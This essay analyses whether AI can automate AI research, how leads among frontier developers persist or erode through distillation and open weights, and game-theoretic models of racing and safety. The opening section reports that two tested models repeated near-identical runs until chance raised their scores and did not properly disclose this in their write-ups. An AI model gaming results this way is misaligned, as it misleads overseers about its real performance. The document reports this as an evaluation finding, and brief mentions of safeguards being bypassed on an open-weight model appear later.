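Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each model to invent a better one using 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

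On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method slowed training, so the figure was only 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not fully match it, which suggests that implementing ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

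This was a single task, and the models that were tested on it fairly are no longer the newest. However, a second test supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tackled the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

The effect on the lead depends on how much all this speeds up the next model. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's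 index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

If Anthropic kept that pace and a rival stayed at the old one, the rival would eventually fall behind by nearly six more months each year. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is unlikely to have stayed at the old pace, judging by its own figures, but no comparable outside estimate exists for it. METR's figure is also sensitive to how it is calculated. Other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. The evidence covers well-specified tasks and may be a poor guide to open-ended research.

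### The case for a runaway lead

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most detailed case that φ could exceed 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a world where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Progress then comes only from software improvements, as algorithms get more out of the same chips.

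Their argument depends on a number, r. Each doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings of software efficiency. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research that the chips can do per day, so if r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. In the notation of the growth equation, φ = 2 − 1/r, so r = 2 gives the runaway row of the table and r = 2/3 gives the row in which the ratio shrinks. Eth and Davidson think the historical data make a value above 1 plausible. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

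A leader that fully automated AI research three months before its closest rival could then make progress in those months that would take years at today's pace. The tests above suggest full automation is still some way off, and the gain also depends on r staying above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

The kind of improvements AI finds may therefore matter as much as the number. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow research gains from deep ones, using as an example a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People devised Muon, a training algorithm that cut the time by 21%. AI systems have contributed to some recent improvements in the contest. In a different task, an AI-written program beat the best human ones by more than 15%, mostly by executing similar ideas better. If AI mainly finds shallow gains faster, the leader might progress quickly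 at first and then slow down while its rivals catch up.

### Compute, time and leaks

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI speeds up a share p of the work m-fold and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/m)

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they could be consistent with its estimate for the company. A 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work doubles the overall speed, and even an infinite speed-up on that 55% would raise it only 2.2-fold. Further gains would require more compute for experiments or AI that can take on more of the remaining work.

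OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and its data suggest that chips are already scarce. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59% the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, evidently because researchers already had other uses for it.

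Davidson has replied that compute need not hold back software progress so much, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and better researchers learn more from each one. This seems right for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less so for ideas that only work, or only fail, at full scale. Large training runs also take time, and a model cannot help build its successor until it is good enough to use. This limits how many successive models the leader or a follower can build this way in a year.

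For now, these limits do not seem to constrain progress much. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up so far.

A compute bottleneck would make an explosion less likely, but it would not necessarily help the follower keep up. In its June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace under full automation to be "determined entirely by the availability of compute" (quoted in Gordon Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). The developer with the most chips would then have the advantage, and shares of compute would matter even more than they do today.

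Leaks are a better protection for followers. GPT-4's early lead did not last. A lead built on automated research might not last either if the improvements are easy to describe, because a departing employee can take a good idea to a rival. Anthropic seems to take the risk of leaks seriously. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

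### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually measure a lag by comparing release dates, but the feedback loop starts when researchers get a model, which may be months earlier. The true lag is

true lag = observed lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If a follower releases a matching model three months after the leader, the true lag may be longer or shorter than three months. It is six months if the leader had used its model internally for four months before release and the follower had used its own for one. If the follower holds back its models for longer than the leader does, the true lag is shorter than the gap between releases. If the leader never releases a model, the public record has no date from which to measure the lag.

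Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Its own engineers could use the model, but outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity work. Keeping a model internal can hide a developer's lead and also increase it. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, according to Second Thoughts, so releasing a better Claude can speed up a rival's research too. An unreleased model speeds up only its owner's research, and rivals cannot copy its outputs. But the owner gives up revenue, which limits how long it can afford to delay a release.

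METR avoided part of the problem by dating models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, but it relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. The public also learned of its findings late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

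OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published curves of their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on such measures. If developers published these curves regularly and included unreleased models, the curves could reveal a growing lead earlier than product launches do. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, so two developers with the same loss could have internal models that differ greatly in how much research they can do.

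## How capability spreads to other developers

The growth equation treated copying as a single rate, s. In practice, capability reaches other developers through several channels, which differ in speed and in what they provide. Developers who read a published paper still have to turn its idea into a model. Open weights give them a finished model, but not the means to make the next one.

### Ideas, staff and cheaper training

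Leading developers publish less than they once did. ChinaTalk's *What It Takes to Compete in AI*, written when GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model, describes their research as "closed-door". But a product launch shows rivals that something is possible, and they can then work out how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several developers had reasoning models within months, some of them using several times less training compute.

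Even a follower that knew the leader's training recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers usually don't know the whole recipe. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), for example, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. There is no good measure of how fast knowledge spreads this way. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI, but leading developers also recruit from trailing developers and universities, and they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Staff moves therefore probably do more to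 keep the leaders level with each other than to help the developers behind them.

Better algorithms make it cheaper to match an older model. If the cost of a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current capability after about 27 months. But the leaders also use better algorithms, and some, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs.

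### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is a faster way for other developers to catch up. The weaker model learns most when those outputs include the stronger model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that at first solved under 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3%, while training on reasoning written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH benchmark, training on answers alone brought the model to 11% and training on reasoning brought it to between 12% and 16%, so there are limits to what a weak model can learn this way.

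In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

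Anthropic's numbers had grown by September, when it accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

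It is hard to tell how much distillation helps. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it lets a developer come close to frontier performance with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train smaller models. R1 correctly answered 71.5% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Of the smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1% correctly, and the one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8%. Reasoning across many kinds of task also takes reinforcement learning, which a follower has to set up and pay for on its own.

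Some capability can be transferred without training. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down its procedures. Another developer's model, Qwen3.5-27B, consulted these notes while working on four kinds of task, and its pooled score rose from 0.730 to 0.800. The gain is modest, but a developer can obtain it from ordinary text.

### Open weights and rented compute

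When a developer releases a model's weights, others get its full capability that day. They usually don't get the training data and code, which is why *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. But they can train the model further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed every gain in its August model, GLM-5.3, to additional training of the base model behind June's GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried the same thing. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open-weight models are catching up because so much progress now comes from this later stage of training.

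Renting compute lets a developer use the knowledge it already has without building a data centre, but doesn't give it new knowledge. The developer has to wait for a cloud company to find spare chips. Rented compute also changes what a release of weights can achieve. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

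### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is the easiest to measure because release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matches each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

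These lags depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The same effect explains part of the larger lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026, because its score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index fell between those of GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, when those models were about four to five months old.

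| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release | Lag when last counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days, 3 December |
| General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days, 3 December |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | about 4–5 months | 6–7 months, October |

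*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held.

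Lags like these can understate how far ahead the leaders are. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A follower may also have trained for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and designing research. Closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, and open-weight models struggled even with those. The AISI results also suggest that the lead is understated, since the lag was longer on the long task, though a few simulated networks are weaker evidence than 70 tasks.

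Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all models on one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark reflects when it was written. Once two models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer show which is better.

Other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of these models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Dating a model by the release of its weights also exaggerates how far behind its developer is. Moonshot, for example, was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights.

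### Why developers have stayed close

The leading closed models are closer to one another in capability than to open-weight models. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, a 3-point gap equals roughly six weeks.

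Similar compute and shared ideas could explain a gap of this size. Suppose that every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, that everyone knows the same algorithms, and that these halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. The effective compute of each developer then grows 4 × 2^(12/8) = 11.3-fold a year, and a developer with R times less compute than the leader trails by

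lag = log(R)/log(11.3) years

Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so R is 1.5 and the predicted lag is two months. Yet Anthropic has often been ahead. Google had more compute than Anthropic and still trailed for much of 2026, until Argon brought it closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Compute seems to explain why these developers have similar capabilities, but not which of them leads.

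The formula is more useful for developers with far less compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. With R = 10, the formula predicts a lag of 11 months, even if the follower knows every algorithm the leader uses. A real lag of four to seven months would mean that the follower cuts the compute it needs by a further factor of about 2.4 to 4.5 in some other way. This fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation surprisingly well, but the inputs are rough. A follower whose compute grows more slowly would also need to save more.

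The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This supports the view that distillation speeds followers up, but it is one company's judgment and doesn't show by how much. Distillation is a poor explanation for parity among the leaders, who keep overtaking one another, because a model that only imitates another has little chance of passing it.

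Release timing may also explain part of the parity. If developers release a model when a rival takes the lead, as OpenAI often did with its updates to GPT-4, public scores will stay close even when the best internal models are further apart.

### Withheld and staged releases

Withholding a model prevents distillation and gives defenders time to prepare. The outsiders with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong capabilities. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

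Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. Either way, withholding Mythos Preview did not stop another developer from approaching its level within months. Caution may not have been the only reason for withholding it. A leaked draft, discussed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #162* (2026), described Mythos as very expensive to run and said it would be made more efficient before any general release.

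Staged releases can also be very short. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and everyone else access 13 days later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai could no longer restrict access this way once the weights were public.

### Limits on distillation

Developers also restrict access by limiting distillation. They block suspicious accounts or make a model's outputs less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

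Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, which is still plenty, while a 99% cut would have left it with 1 billion, which might not be enough. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to close. There is no evidence yet that the limits have slowed anyone's next model. If they work, open-weight models should fall further behind during 2027.

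### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips limit the ability to build models and run them at scale. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe how Chinese developers soon turned to open-weight models as they scrambled to respond to these restrictions and to ChatGPT.

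The export controls probably contribute to the large difference in compute between the United States and China, though American companies also spend far more. Their effect on capability is less clear. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically, and that the capability gap has changed little. It expects the controls to help prevent Chinese developers from catching up over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

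Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that China's fast progress doesn't prove they have failed, because much of that progress comes from distillation, and large-scale distillation itself takes advanced chips. The estimates above make the claim about distillation's role plausible, but collecting a model's outputs takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model from scratch. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. In December 2026, Lambert still listed a "remote access loophole" among the month's topics in *Podcast #21*.

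### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to its Fable and Mythos models. The letter required a licence to provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

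For those 18 days, the order kept foreign developers from using or distilling the two models. It did not affect the material they had already collected, and it could not affect rival models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew wide attention while the order was in force, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as able to match an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, at tasks that require acting independently.

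*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. The claim was somewhat premature, since GLM-5.2 scored well below Mythos on AISI's tests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer tests within about five months of Mythos 5's release, so an order like this could have delayed the spread of Mythos 5's cyber capabilities by months at most.

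### Using a model and building one

Capable models become cheaper and available to more people every year. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

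None of this gives users the chips, data or staff to train a frontier model. Thousands of businesses can run open-weight models that only a handful of companies make. Cheap access may even make businesses less likely to try training their own, because a company that can rent or download a good model has little reason to pay to develop one. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers of open-weight models, Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

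Further training is a middle case. A developer that starts from downloaded weights can build a strong specialised model and perhaps a much better general one, as Z.ai did with its own base. But it still depends on another developer to publish the next base model, and whether that will happen is uncertain. Meta argued for open models in 2024, was later reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed, and then planned to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If such developers stopped publishing weights, existing copies would keep working, but the companies that build on them would fall further behind with each new closed model.

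## How the number of competing developers affects their caution

Copying keeps several developers near the frontier, so each must decide how careful to be while others are close behind. Caution takes time, compute and staff that could go into a better model. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice, and in most of them an additional rival makes everyone less careful. The models differ on why this happens and on how much one more rival matters once there are two or three.

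### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

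A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters, relative to skipping precautions, in deciding who wins. When μ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, even itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The extra danger, ε, only matters if the team wins. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the cost:

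s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. At any given safety level, cutting corners is just as useful with five teams as with two, but each team's own carelessness is less likely to matter, so the team worries less about it.

Weak teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. This changes if teams also know each other's capabilities, because the only capability gap that then matters is the first team's lead over the second, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. That is worthwhile only if s − Δ exceeds (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second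 team gains nothing by overtaking. The table applies the formulas to two and five teams.

| μ | e | What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | Every capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Every capability | 42% | 67% |
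| 5 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Every capability | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This result depends partly on their model's rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that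 they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information can therefore be safer than private information.

### Developers that watch each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

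What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.
- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of moving only as fast as safety knowledge advances. If the danger is smaller than that, the two firms together are better off racing. The upper cutoff is what a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is greater than that, the leader is better off slowing at least briefly, even if its rival keeps racing.

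With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so this can happen over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits more.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide a new model for a time L before deploying it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that firms may race until disaster if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if they trust too little that the rival is rational.

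This seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest, but Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to reward restraint. Today's developers are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because they release models every few months and react to each other. A final sprint to a decisive breakthrough would be more like Armstrong's model.

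Fudenberg and Koh's results cover only two firms. With ten, each would have to watch nine others, and one that kept racing could spoil the arrangement for the rest, so pacing would probably be harder to sustain.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

It might seem that a terrible enough risk would stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not, because a developer that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I and creates a prize V with probability π. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If all goes well, the player that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

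leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). If I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, that threshold is 12.5 however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). With the same values, this second threshold is 37.5 when D = 100 and 262.5 when D = 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in this range expects to lose by deploying but still deploys, because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

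Good intentions can make this worse. A player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's gains an extra D(π(self) − π(rival)) from going first. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and the cost of a catastrophe is 100, the extra gain is 10. This offsets the whole cost of deployment and lowers the threshold from 12.5 to zero. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have justified their companies' participation in the race.

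The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not make disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so a high enough hazard discourages racing. Tan also describes a two-player model from RAND in which restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI would exceed the first mover's gain, although RAND expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration.

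The disagreement is therefore about whether one developer's caution reduces the total risk. A developer a year ahead of everyone else can reduce it a lot by waiting, but one of ten developers with similar models can hardly reduce it at all, so the number of developers probably matters more than Tan's two-player model implies. Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any pair of players in a larger group, in which case two rivals would be enough to cause the problem.

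### Splitting resources among more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI, if any firm reaches it, is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

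In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. Limits on chips might therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a dispersed one. Consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances in the model, as can a cautious public developer.

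The result about splitting resources assumes that the total amount of resources stays the same. This assumption fits a company that breaks up, or developers bidding for a limited supply of chips. It fits less well when a new developer brings additional money, as xAI did, because the industry then has more to spend on both speed and safety.

Competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, which can lead to too little deployment. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Distillation and shared methods make models more alike, so the copying that keeps followers close to the leaders may also give them less reason to wait.

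### Measuring the pressure to hurry

Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each cause contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any developer eliminates the potential gains of all of them. One developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it.

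Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan calls the resulting fall in cumulative hazard, per extra month of delay, the value of a month (V here, though it is unrelated to Tan's prize). Developers acting together would accept another month if V were at least r, the monthly discount rate. A developer racing against N − 1 others accepts it only if

V ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is ordinary impatience. The second is the hazard externality: each developer counts only one Nth of the danger its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner. The third is the contest for the prize, where κ measures how much an early finish improves a developer's odds and π is now the prize's share of everything the developers could gain. For three developers, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. The three terms are then 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, so a racing developer would require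 about 33 times as much added safety to accept a month of delay as a coordinated industry would.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
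| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between three racing developers and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

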